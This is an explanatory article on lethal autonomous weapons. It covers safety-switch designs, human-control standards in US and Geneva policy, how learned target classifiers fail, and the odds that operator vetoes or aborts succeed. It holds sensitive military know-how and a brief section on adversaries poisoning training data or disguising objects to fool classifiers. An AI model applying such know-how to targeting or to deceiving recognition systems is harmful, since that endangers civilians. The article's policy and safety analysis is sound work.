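# Lethal autonomous weapons: the safety switch, human override and learned target classifiers

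## Autonomous weapons and the idea of a safety switch

A lethal autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Such weapons are older than the current argument about artificial intelligence. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other countries have since adopted it. Armed forces have so far used weapons like it mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, as Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Machine learning is changing that by letting weapons search for more kinds of target in busier surroundings, where a mistake is more likely to kill someone who has no part in the war.

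One proposed answer is to require every such weapon to have a safety switch, meaning some way to stop it. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (the GGE on LAWS) agreed on a set of elements for possible rules in September 2026, but the CCW's review conference in November ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States has had its own policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, since 2012, and the debate there now includes a bill, the HALO Act.

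### The steps of an attack

What a switch can interrupt depends on where in an attack it acts. Armed forces split an attack into steps, though they do not all count them the same way. NATO's procedure for targets that appear without warning runs find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense several published doctrines into four phases, and autonomous weapons take part only in the phase in which forces carry out the mission. For following one weapon through one attack, five steps will do:

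1. **Detect.** A sensor picks something up, such as a radar echo or a shape in a video frame. People can act in advance, by deciding where and when the sensor searches.
2. **Identify.** The operator or the weapon's software works out what the thing is. An operator who sees the same data can disagree with the software.
3. **Select.** One of the things identified becomes the target. A person can make the choice, approve the software's choice or refuse it.
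4. **Engage.** The weapon fires, or the munition dives. A person can call this off until the moment of firing, and afterwards only if the munition still accepts commands.
5. **Assess.** Someone, or the weapon itself, checks the result. A person can prevent the next attack at this point but cannot undo the last one.

People begin selecting targets before any sensor is switched on. In a planned NATO operation, political leaders decide which sets of targets the force may consider, intelligence staff list candidates, and reviewers check that each candidate is a lawful military objective. Just before firing, the crew must confirm that the target in front of them is the one on the list. Sari concludes that selection is a gradual narrowing, and that people do part of it even when the weapon is fully autonomous. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that loiters over an area looking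 for radars. People choose the area and the kind of target. The Harpy compares each radar signal it receives with a library of known hostile signatures and attacks a match without anyone confirming it first. Sari is right that people have a real share in the choice, but their whole share comes before the weapon has detected anything, and those who demand a switch mostly want some say after that.

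### In, on and out of the loop

The best-known definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of Directive 3000.09. A *semi-autonomous weapon* is meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. With a homing missile, for example, the aircrew picks a particular radar station and the missile steers itself there. An *autonomous weapon* can select and engage targets by itself once activated. An *operator-supervised weapon* is an autonomous weapon designed so that the operator can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

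Many writers describe human control in terms of a loop, the cycle from detection to firing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, matches these terms to the types of weapon. With a semi-autonomous weapon, the human is *in the loop*, because a person must choose the target before the weapon engages it. With an operator-supervised weapon, such as a Phalanx with a sailor at the console, the human is *on the loop*, watching and able to halt it. The human is *out of the loop* when the weapon selects and engages targets with nobody in a position to intervene, as with a Harpy after launch.

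The terms for a human's place in the loop are less precise than they sound. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop. It classes both the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome missile defence as out of the loop, because a person monitors and reacts far too slowly to keep up with them. The entry also describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its zone. The commander who turned it on can turn it off, but according to the entry, this does not put a human on the loop. That view is useful for thinking about safety switches, because an off button is of little use to someone who has no time to press it.

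The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on the meaning of "specific target group". The Pentagon counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A missile sent against a particular column on the road is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain model in the valley is autonomous. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva group, made nearly the same distinction on the last day of its talks. According to the United Nations transcript, he counted a formation picked out by the attackers as a specific group, but not a class of targets within which the system finds its own objects. Sari adds that users can make a semi-autonomous missile autonomous without changing its hardware, by widening the search until its seeker may lock on to any member of a class.

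None of these definitions mentions artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon need not contain any, and that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons, although the Geneva talks have left mines to a separate protocol. Militaries can also use AI in targeting without using an autonomous weapon. Decision-support systems such as the Pentagon's Project Maven, which labels objects in drone video and satellite images for analysts, apply no force themselves and do harm only if people act on a wrong output. The categories are still in dispute. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the American definitions need an update.

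### What the law asks of the attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs all of these weapons. *Distinction* means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, not civilian objects or civilians who take no direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful and to spare civilians.

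These duties fall on states and people. The Geneva experts wrote this into their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), and added that machines bear no obligations. This leaves open when a person must have checked that a target is lawful if the weapon finds that target itself an hour after launch. On Sari's reading, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants the operator to finish the check before activating the weapon. Sari thinks this cannot be done in full, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack and nobody knows which object that is until the weapon has identified it. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because nobody can weigh the harm around a target before knowing what and where the target is. If Sari is right, either the machine or a person with some power to intervene must do part of the checking after activation.

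### Four kinds of switch

"Safety switch" is not a legal term. Directive 3000.09 refers to operators who "override" a weapon or "terminate" an engagement, and to an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. The Geneva draft of December 2025 uses the word "deactivated" and also refers to self-destruction, self-deactivation and self-neutralisation. These terms cover four different mechanisms, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

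| Kind of switch | When it acts | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before firing | Before engagement | The weapon holds its fire |
| Veto | Before engagement | The weapon fires |
| Abort after launch | During engagement | The munition carries on to the target |
| Automatic stop | At any step, once the weapon reaches a preset limit | The weapon stops anyway |

If the operator is distracted, dead or cut off by jamming, a weapon that waits for approval does not attack but a weapon subject to a veto does, even though both can give the operator the same screen and the same few seconds to decide. An abort has the same weakness as a veto and needs a working link to a munition already on its way. An automatic stop needs no link and no operator, but it can respond only to conditions that someone anticipated, such as a time limit, the edge of an area or the loss of the signal.

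Rules often mix these kinds in one sentence. Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must either terminate the engagement or obtain further input from the operator. Its designers may therefore choose between an automatic stop and a fresh approval. Under the Geneva draft, which was looser still, states were to ensure that a weapon could be "deactivated in a timely manner and/or" contained a mechanism to destroy or disable itself. Taken literally, "and/or" would allow a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it eventually destroys itself. The same draft listed limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Designers can turn such limits into automatic stops, though planners can also impose them just by choosing when and where to launch.

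All four kinds have a drawback, because a switch that stops bad attacks will also stop some good ones. The U.S. Department of Defense acknowledges this in its definition of failure, where reducing failures means bringing unintended attacks down to an acceptable level while still accomplishing the mission, rather than minimizing risk by never firing.

### Three standards of human control

A switch is a device, and most of the political argument concerns the standard that such devices should help to meet. Three wordings compete.

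Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, put forward the phrase *meaningful human control* in 2013. The phrase means that people must substantively control each use of force, so pressing a button without understanding what will follow is not enough. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) explains that this is difficult with autonomous weapons because the user does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where the force will land. Article 36 wants to prohibit any weapon that lacks such control, including one that requires only nominal human input. Other organisations have adopted the phrase. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is impossible without meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the need for it urgent, and the ICRC used the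 phrase in the title of its November statement (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Directive 3000.09 applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper as stating that "there is not a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" for every context. It also explains that the standard does not require manual control of the weapon, but does require people to be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. A commander can exercise that judgment once, before launch, so a weapon with no abort could in principle meet the standard. However, the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI separately call for an ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended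 behaviour.

*Context-appropriate human judgement and control* is the Geneva compromise, but its wording changed during the talks. The draft of July 2024 had "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". By 2025 the wording included "control", and under the December draft this judgement and control was necessary for complying with international law. In the last week of talks in September 2026, the phrase became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier version but accepted the new one because it made clear that humans exercise the control.

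Using both "control" and "judgement" gave each camp a word it could cite, but did not settle when a person has to exercise either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists, among the questions before delegates in 2025, whether "context-appropriate" allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. On the final day, Turkey placed on record its view that the words create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Russia accepts that human control is important for complying with IHL but would leave its forms and methods to each state.

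The choice of wording affects how the Harpy would be judged. An officer who knows the area and launches the munition against hostile radars has clearly exercised judgment, and an American reviewer could call the level appropriate. A campaigner would ask what the officer still controls once the Harpy is in the air, and an abort command would be part of a good answer. Under the Geneva wording, either could claim to be right, depending on how many civilians are in the area and how long the munition stays in the air.

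The Harpy matches signals against a library that people can inspect. A learned classifier instead sorts sensor data by patterns fitted to training examples, and nobody has written down the rule it uses to label one vehicle a tank and another a tractor. The officer who approves the launch may therefore not know what the weapon will treat as a target, and an operator who can veto or abort the attack has to notice an error without being able to see its cause.

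## How a learned classifier selects a target and how it goes wrong

A learned classifier is one step in the process that turns sensor data into a target for the weapon to steer toward. Engineers fit the classifier's weights, the numbers inside it, to many labelled examples. Most of the errors in this section arise in the classifier, but whether an error leads to an attack also depends on the surrounding software.

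### From sensor data to a track

A drone that films a road in search of tanks needs software to find things worth examining and then work out what they are. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) describes these two stages for synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds pictures of the ground from radar echoes. *Detection* picks out the regions of a large image that may contain a target, and *classification* assigns each region to a category. Many newer systems do both in a single pass through one neural network.

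For each region, the network typically produces one score per category. Its last layer scales the scores so that they lie between zero and one and add up to one. A vehicle might get 0.91 for tank, 0.06 for tractor and 0.03 for truck. The software then compares the tank score with the decision threshold. This vehicle counts as a target if the threshold is 0.90, but not if it is 0.95. If the weapon does not need human approval, it selects its target through this comparison.

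A weapon cannot aim from a single frame of video, so a tracker links detections in successive frames that probably come from the same object and estimates where the object is heading. Tracking also filters out some mistakes. For example, designers can require a high tank score in eight frames out of ten, which removes a misreading caused by a flash of sunlight. This rule does little against an error with a lasting cause, because a tractor that resembles a tank in the first frame will probably still resemble one in the tenth.

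### Written signatures and learned categories

Older weapons recognise targets by signatures that people chose. A heat-seeking missile steers towards a hot spot, and an engineer can read the Harpy's library of signatures and list what will trigger an attack. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) classes the Harpy as a conventional weapon because its simple tracking functions make it predictable. ARI, an American policy group, makes a similar point about the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, which run on if-then rules. Both have been involved in fatal accidents, but engineers could trace the systems' logic afterwards.

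Nobody can hand-write a rule in code that captures what a tank looks like from every side, half hidden by a hedge, in the rain. Deep learning avoids this problem by training a many-layered network directly on raw data. *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020) explains that such a network can draw distinctions that its human trainers could not have expressed as an algorithm. This makes the technique attractive to armed forces, and it also makes the result opaque. Anyone with access can print out the network's millions of weights, but they are not labelled with the features they help detect, such as a gun barrel or a caterpillar track.

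Heat maps mark the parts of a picture that contributed most to the label, but they don't show which features in those parts produced it. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) presents such maps for a model that identifies types of military vehicle. On a clear picture, the marked area lay on the vehicle. When simulated rain covered 20% of the picture, the marked area began to spread into the background, and at 70% most of it lay off the vehicle.

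How well tests predict a model's behaviour also depends on whether it keeps learning after deployment. If engineers freeze the weights before use, the model keeps treating the same input in the same way, so earlier test results still apply. Hua is mainly concerned with weapons that continue to learn in the field by trial and error, which makes their behaviour hard to predict. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, warn that a self-adapting weapon may alter its own operating parameters beyond what its operators can monitor. Freezing the weights prevents this, but a frozen model can become less accurate when conditions change. In Colijn and Podar's example, an army changes its uniforms, and a model that learned the old ones recognises soldiers less well.

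### Sensitivity, false alarms and precision

Testers compare a model's output with the truth and count four outcomes. True positives (TP) are targets that the model flags, and false negatives (FN) are targets that it misses. False positives (FP) are other things that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are other things that it leaves alone. Three ratios follow:

- *Sensitivity* = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the model flags. Papers on computer vision call it recall.
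- *False-positive rate* = FP / (FP + TN), the share of everything else that the model flags by mistake.
- *Precision* = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged objects that really are targets.

A classifier can have high sensitivity and a low false-positive rate but still have poor precision. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are lawful targets. At a loose threshold, the classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. At a strict threshold, the figures are 80% and 0.2%.

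| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 95 | 80 |
| Targets missed | 5 | 20 |
| Other vehicles flagged | 198 | about 20 |
| Precision | 32% | about 80% |
| Share of all 10,000 vehicles labelled correctly | 98.0% | 99.6% |

At the loose threshold the model is 98% accurate, but a weapon that attacked everything it flagged would hit two wrong vehicles for every right one. A model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, because 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles are not targets. The strict threshold removes nine tenths of the wrong flags but misses 15 more targets, which a commander under attack may not accept.

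The cause is the rarity of targets. If a share *p* of the vehicles are targets, then

precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*)).

On a test set made up half of targets and half of other vehicles, the loose threshold would give a precision of 98%. In the example, where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, it gives 32%. Precision also falls during a battle as targets are destroyed, though the model and threshold stay the same. Once the attackers have destroyed 90 of the 100 targets, even the strict threshold yields about 8 correct flags and 20 wrong ones, a precision of 29%.

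Real detectors can differ widely on this trade-off. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 labelled objects. Users tell these detectors in words what to look for, and their developers had trained them mainly on pictures taken from the ground. OWLv2 found 21,408 objects and raised 47,058 false alarms. Grounding DINO raised only 160 false alarms when the phrase "aerial view of" preceded each category, but it found only 2,014 of the 86,558 objects. These are different models, not one model at two thresholds, and neither had any training on aerial pictures. Tsourveloudis thinks OWLv2's behaviour might suit a search-and-rescue team whose members can discard false alarms, but rules it out for fully autonomous use.

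Such papers may define "false positive rate" differently from the sense used above. The 69% rate that Tsourveloudis gives for OWLv2 is the share of its detections that were wrong, which is one minus precision. A false-positive rate in the sense used above can't be calculated for a detector, because a detector can draw a box anywhere in an image, so there is no fixed number of non-targets.

### What a score of 0.91 means

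It is tempting to read a tank score of 0.91 as a 91% chance that the object is a tank. That reading is correct only if the classifier is *calibrated*, which means that for every score *s*

P(tank | score = *s*) = *s*.

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the practical version: of the predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80% are correct. To measure how far a model departs from this, testers sort its predictions into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its actual share of correct answers. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

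ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share correctᵦ − average scoreᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *N* is the total.

A threshold works as intended only if the classifier's scores are calibrated. Suppose a commander regards a wrong attack as nine times as bad as a missed target. An attack is then worthwhile only if the probability *p* of a real target satisfies *p* > 9 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 0.9. IHL does not specify this ratio, but anyone who sets a threshold has chosen one, knowingly or not. If only 60% of objects with a score of 0.9 are tanks, the weapon applies a much laxer standard than the commander chose.

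A network's design does not guarantee calibration. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) notes that the last layer makes the scores obey the axioms of probability without making them accurate, and shows an image classifier whose scores lay too close to zero or one. In the simulations in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025), predicted probabilities became more inflated as one of the two classes became rarer.

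A model can also lose its calibration on new data. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a test on pictures of digits in which the calibration error was 1.54% on the kinds of image used for training and 16.2% on another collection. The mechanism is general, although pictures of digits are very different from pictures of tanks. A stricter threshold is a poor remedy for this problem because it removes only the errors with low scores.

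### Scenery as evidence

A model that nobody can read may have learned something other than what its trainers intended. Training reinforces any pattern that separates the categories in the examples, even if it has nothing to do with the vehicles themselves. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) measured this using MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. A modern network identified the right vehicle in 99.1% of the test images. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, including the vehicle, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and retrained the network. It still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

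The network can also identify targets from the vehicle alone. With everything else blanked out, accuracy was 98.5%. A score of 99% therefore does not show a buyer whether the network relies on the vehicle or on the rest of the image. Researchers have known about this problem in MSTAR since about 2004. A newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, was designed to avoid it by including 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, but Shaya found the same shortcut there. With the vehicle removed, the network scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

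Relying on the background reduces accuracy on unfamiliar terrain. In another test, Shaya trained the network on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on new images from those scenes and 22.8% on images from a factory, a town and woodland. Blanking out the background raised the second figure to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors, but removing it recovered only a small part of the lost accuracy. A larger model, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied more heavily on the background in the tests on familiar scenes and scored 16.8% in the new ones.

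These figures do not translate directly into a weapon's error rate. Telling apart 40 models of car, van and truck is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a military developer would have more data and could blank out backgrounds during training. But the weakness did not show up at all in the ordinary test score, and that finding does apply to weapons.

### Unfamiliar places, angles and weather

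Shaya's change of scene is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Some shift is inevitable in war, since armies fight in places, seasons and weather they did not choose. ARI cites Project Maven, whose software was trained on footage of the American war in Afghanistan. When analysts tried it on refugee movements in Ukraine after the Russian invasion, it was of little use until developers added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data.

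Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show roughly how large the effect is. Many use *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over all thresholds and rewards boxes that fit the object closely, so it is not the percentage of vehicles found.

Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a vehicle detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. It scored 63.3 on new images from the same sources, 50.8 on Kust4K, an unfamiliar dataset with a similar view from above, and 25.6 on VTUAV, whose drones flew at only 5 to 20 metres. Part of the drop on VTUAV may be because that dataset is harder. Training on real infrared images from VTUAV raised the detector's score there to 52.3, so unfamiliarity accounted for about 27 points, or half of what the detector could achieve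 with local examples.

Eker and colleagues also tested an easier remedy. They used an image generator to turn ordinary colour pictures from the new datasets into artificial infrared ones, then trained on those. The score rose to 60.1 on Kust4K and 38.4 on VTUAV. Converting the colour pictures to greyscale instead gave 59.3 and 33.7, which suggests that much of the benefit came from showing the detector the right kind of scene. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) likewise reports gains of 4 to 23% from generated aerial images, compared with training on the original location alone. Training can therefore reduce the errors caused by distribution shift, provided that somebody can obtain pictures of the new place before the weapon is needed there.

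Military data of this kind are scarce, and civilian models perform poorly on military targets. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of freely available detectors on STORE, a non-public European collection that includes footage of T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles in France and Norway. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3%. None reached 10% on a stricter version of the measure for objects seen from the air and smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities improved results on aerial footage but worsened them on footage from the ground.

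Liezenga and colleagues point out that their scoring was sometimes stricter than a soldier would be, since it penalised a box that enclosed a tank but left out its gun barrel. None of the detectors had been trained on military images such as STORE's, so the test gives little evidence of how well purpose-built systems would perform. It is evidence against the idea that a small armed group could download a detector and use it to find tanks reliably.

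A classifier can also be less accurate when it sees a target from an unfamiliar angle. Shaya trained a network on radar images taken at one downward angle and tested it at others. Accuracy was 83 to 89% at the training angle, but averaged 57% when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39% when it differed by 30 and 26% when it differed by 45. Training at several angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same.

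A further experiment in the same study imitated an incomplete reference library. Most vehicle types had training images at the new angle, but a quarter of them did not. With a 45-degree difference in angle, the network recognised the missing types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at the new angle. It assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to types it had seen at that angle. It did fairly well on the types that were in the library, so a user would have had reason to trust it. This is worrying for a weapon, because an incomplete library leads the network to give a confident wrong name when an analyst would want "unknown".

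Weather can undo most of the benefit of extra training. Van Woerden and colleagues collected pictures of 18 types of military vehicle and tested models from the CLIP family, which match pictures to written descriptions. One model named 55.6% of the vehicles correctly without special training, and training its final layer on 16 pictures of each type raised this to 88.0%. When the researchers added increasing amounts of artificial snow to the pictures, the model kept an average of 54.0% of its clear-weather accuracy before the extra training and 36.0% after it. These shares imply an average accuracy in snow of about 30% before training and 32% after, a gain of about 2 points compared with 32 in clear pictures.

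Better models narrow this gap. The largest one in the comparison correctly identified 88.5% of the vehicles with no special training. In the artificial snow it kept 71.4% of that accuracy, so it identified about 63% of them. Its size is a drawback for a small munition, which has to run its software on a computer it can carry.

A weapon could in principle check whether its input looks unfamiliar and hold fire if it does. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, examines whether such a check predicts mistakes. The researchers trained networks on simulated radar images with added noise and used a standard method to flag inputs far from the training data. The method flagged between 48 and 92% of the simulated images without noise, depending on the network, yet the networks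 classified those images well. It flagged far fewer of the real radar images, which the networks classified less accurately. Among the four networks the researchers examined closely, the one with the most flags on real images from a much steeper angle was also the most accurate on those images. They conclude that a test for unfamiliarity cannot replace a test of whether the classifier is right.

Limited time also makes it harder to detect a shift in the imagery. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compared methods that examine a whole window of images with methods that judge one image at a time. The window methods were generally better at detecting a shift but slower, so a munition seconds from its target would have to rely on the less effective single-image methods.

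### Deliberate deception

The errors described so far are accidental, but in war the other side also tries to cause them. ARI describes two broad ways this could happen. An adversary may tamper with the training data so that the model learns a wrong association before it is deployed, or may change the appearance of real objects so that a sound model misclassifies them. In one well-known demonstration, researchers slightly altered a stop sign, and an image-recognition system classified it with high confidence as a speed-limit sign.

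Decoys and camouflage work on human gunners and simple seekers too, but deception also makes a learned classifier's test results less useful. An error rate measured on ordinary images describes average conditions, while an adversary looks for the worst case and then repeats it. If an army gives every munition the same frozen model, a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. ARI argues for keeping people involved because they can recognise manipulation that an algorithm misses. That is plausible for an altered road sign, which still looks like a stop sign to any driver, but keeping people involved helps less if the operator sees only a box on a screen labelled "tank".

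### What appearance leaves out

Even a perfect classifier would identify only what something looks like, but whether it may lawfully be attacked often depends on other facts. IHL protects people who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier lying still in a field may be asleep, injured or taking aim, and can look much the same from above in each case. A tank can look the same after its crew has agreed over the radio to surrender. A civilian's protection depends on what he is doing at the time, so the same man in the same pickup truck may be a lawful target in the morning but not in the afternoon.

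Training data cannot easily fill this gap, because people have to label the examples. A person can confidently mark a tank in a picture, but to mark "combatants" in drone footage they have to rely on signs such as a uniform or a rifle. The model then learns those signs, along with any mistakes the labellers made, such as marking a shepherd or a policeman as a combatant. Liezenga and colleagues faced a simpler version of this problem. Their civilian training data had no category for tanks, so they merged cars and armoured vehicles into a single "vehicle" class, and they note that a human operator would have to judge the threat.

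Defenders of the technology reply that it should not be judged by what it can tell from a single picture. Some temporary states are visible. The aerial dataset that Tsourveloudis used has separate categories for working and non-working chimneys, which a detector can tell apart by the smoke. As Eker and colleagues explain, infrared sensors detect engine heat that an ordinary camera does not, which might help to distinguish a vehicle in use from an abandoned one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines sources, Palantir's MetaConstellation, which gives human analysts satellite images, radar, sound detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts together. Hua argues that weapons that learn could one day use such volumes of data to reduce civilian casualties, and that requiring human approval before each attack might even hinder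 this.

The reply is strong when the missing fact leaves a physical trace. A second sensor can show that an engine is cold, and an hour of video can show that a truck has been delivering bread. The reply is much weaker for surrender and civilian status, which depend on what people intend and what they have communicated to each other. Hua's argument is also about future weapons and isn't based on measurements of how well any system recognises surrender or civilian status. MetaConstellation serves analysts who can wait for another satellite pass, but a munition over its target has only its own sensors, the information its crew loaded before launch, and any updates that still reach it.

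## How an operator can approve, veto or stop an attack

An operator sometimes knows things that a munition cannot sense, for example that a tank's crew surrendered by radio a minute ago. To save that crew, the operator has to get a command to the weapon in time to stop the attack. The weapon can wait for approval, proceed unless the operator vetoes the attack, or accept a cancellation after launch.

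The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends checkpoints at which whoever controls the weapon reviews what the autonomous software plans to do. It advises engineers to build these checkpoints from conventional software, because they can test that more thoroughly than a learned model. Programmes may depart from this advice if they document their reasons.

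### Approval before firing

The Switchblade, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a small munition that soldiers launch from a tube. It circles over an area and sends back live video. A person must complete an arming sequence that confirms the target, according to the company announcement *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020).

The Department of Defense recommends splitting a firing command into two messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it, with the operator taking a separate action to send each. The weapon should check that both messages are valid, contain the weapon's identifier and arrive in the right order. This should prevent a stray touch on the screen or a single software fault from firing the weapon. If the operator does nothing, the weapon does not fire.

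An approval can go out of date. An operator may approve an attack on a pickup truck, which then stops to let children climb in. The Department of Defense therefore recommends that target approvals expire after a time that suits the mission.

Approval need not come from a person looking at the target, which weakens it as a safeguard. Under the Pentagon's guidance, the "control entity" that consents to firing can be software if an operator has set or checked the criteria. One example in the guidance treats the launch itself as authorization to fire. The guidance states a preference for human control of firing, and it requires a human decision on each human target unless senior officials have reviewed the system. A buyer who reads that a weapon "requires approval" should still ask who or what gives the approval, what it covers and when it is given.

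### Veto

The Phalanx ship-defence gun can work by approval or by veto. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and the operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the computer searches for targets, tracks and evaluates them, fires without waiting for the operator, and checks whether it has destroyed them. The operator watches from a control panel and can break off the engagement with a manual override.

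An operator has little time to veto an attack by a close-in gun. Kunstmann (2025), in the US Navy article *Close-in Weapons Systems*, says the Navy uses these guns to respond faster than a human can. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, an early version of Phalanx ranked the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engaged at 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 5,500 metres in between in about 18 seconds. At 700 metres per second, it takes about 8. The operator can still stop the gun after it opens fire but cannot recall rounds already in the air.

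Firing by default is easier to justify on a warship than over a road full of traffic. A missile that gets through may kill much of the crew, and few civilian objects fly at a ship that fast.

### Abort after launch

In AIN (2015), a spokesman for AeroVironment said that Switchblade operators can still call off an attack during the final approach if they notice a civilian in danger. The company calls this a "wave-off". The munition then flies on and can attack again later.

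A patent, AeroVironment's *Multimode unmanned aerial vehicle*, describes how such a wave-off can work:

1. The drone circles in search mode and sends video to the operator.
2. The operator, or the drone's own software, switches it to homing mode, and it dives at the target.
3. During the dive, the drone's processor repeatedly checks for a signal to change mode.
4. If the signal arrives in time, the drone pulls away and returns to searching, in some versions to the point where it began the dive. If no signal arrives, it keeps homing.

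The abort has a deadline because the drone needs time to turn. In some versions, the signal must arrive at least two seconds before the drone's closest approach to the target. A constant sideways acceleration *a* moves the drone off its path by ½*at*² in time *t*. At twice the acceleration of gravity, roughly the patent's figure for the last possible moment of abort, the drone shifts about 39 metres in two seconds. In half a second it shifts only 2.5 metres, so a late command would barely change where the warhead ends up.

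Publicity for the feature is less exact about the time limit. The company announcement in ASDNews says operators can cancel "within seconds of impact", and the naval magazine Seapower reports that they can abort "at any time". No winged munition can turn away instantly, but the limit for the weapon in service may differ from the one in the patent, since a patent describes possible designs.

AeroVironment also describes using the dive to get a better look at the target. A small camera may show too little detail from a distance, so the operator can start an attack run, look from closer up and then call the drone off. This could prevent mistakes, but it makes the strike the default while the operator is still deciding. If the command to cancel doesn't reach the drone, it carries out the attack.

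### The chance that an override works

For a veto or an abort to avert a wrong attack, four things must go right. The operator must notice the error (N), decide correctly to stop the attack (D) and get the command to the weapon in time (T), and the weapon must obey (O). The chance that all four happen is

P(averted) = P(N) × P(D | N) × P(T | N, D) × P(O | N, D, T).

The vertical bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that one step succeeds if the earlier ones have. With invented values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the product is 0.43, so a switch that works 99 times out of 100 would avert fewer than half of the wrong attacks.

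Making the weapon obey every time would barely change the overall chance, which would still round to 43%. Raising the chance of noticing from 60% to 90% would bring it to 64%. Improving one step can also make another worse. If operators took longer over each case, they might decide correctly 95% of the time instead of 80%, but if only 60% of their commands then arrived in time, the overall chance would fall to 34%.

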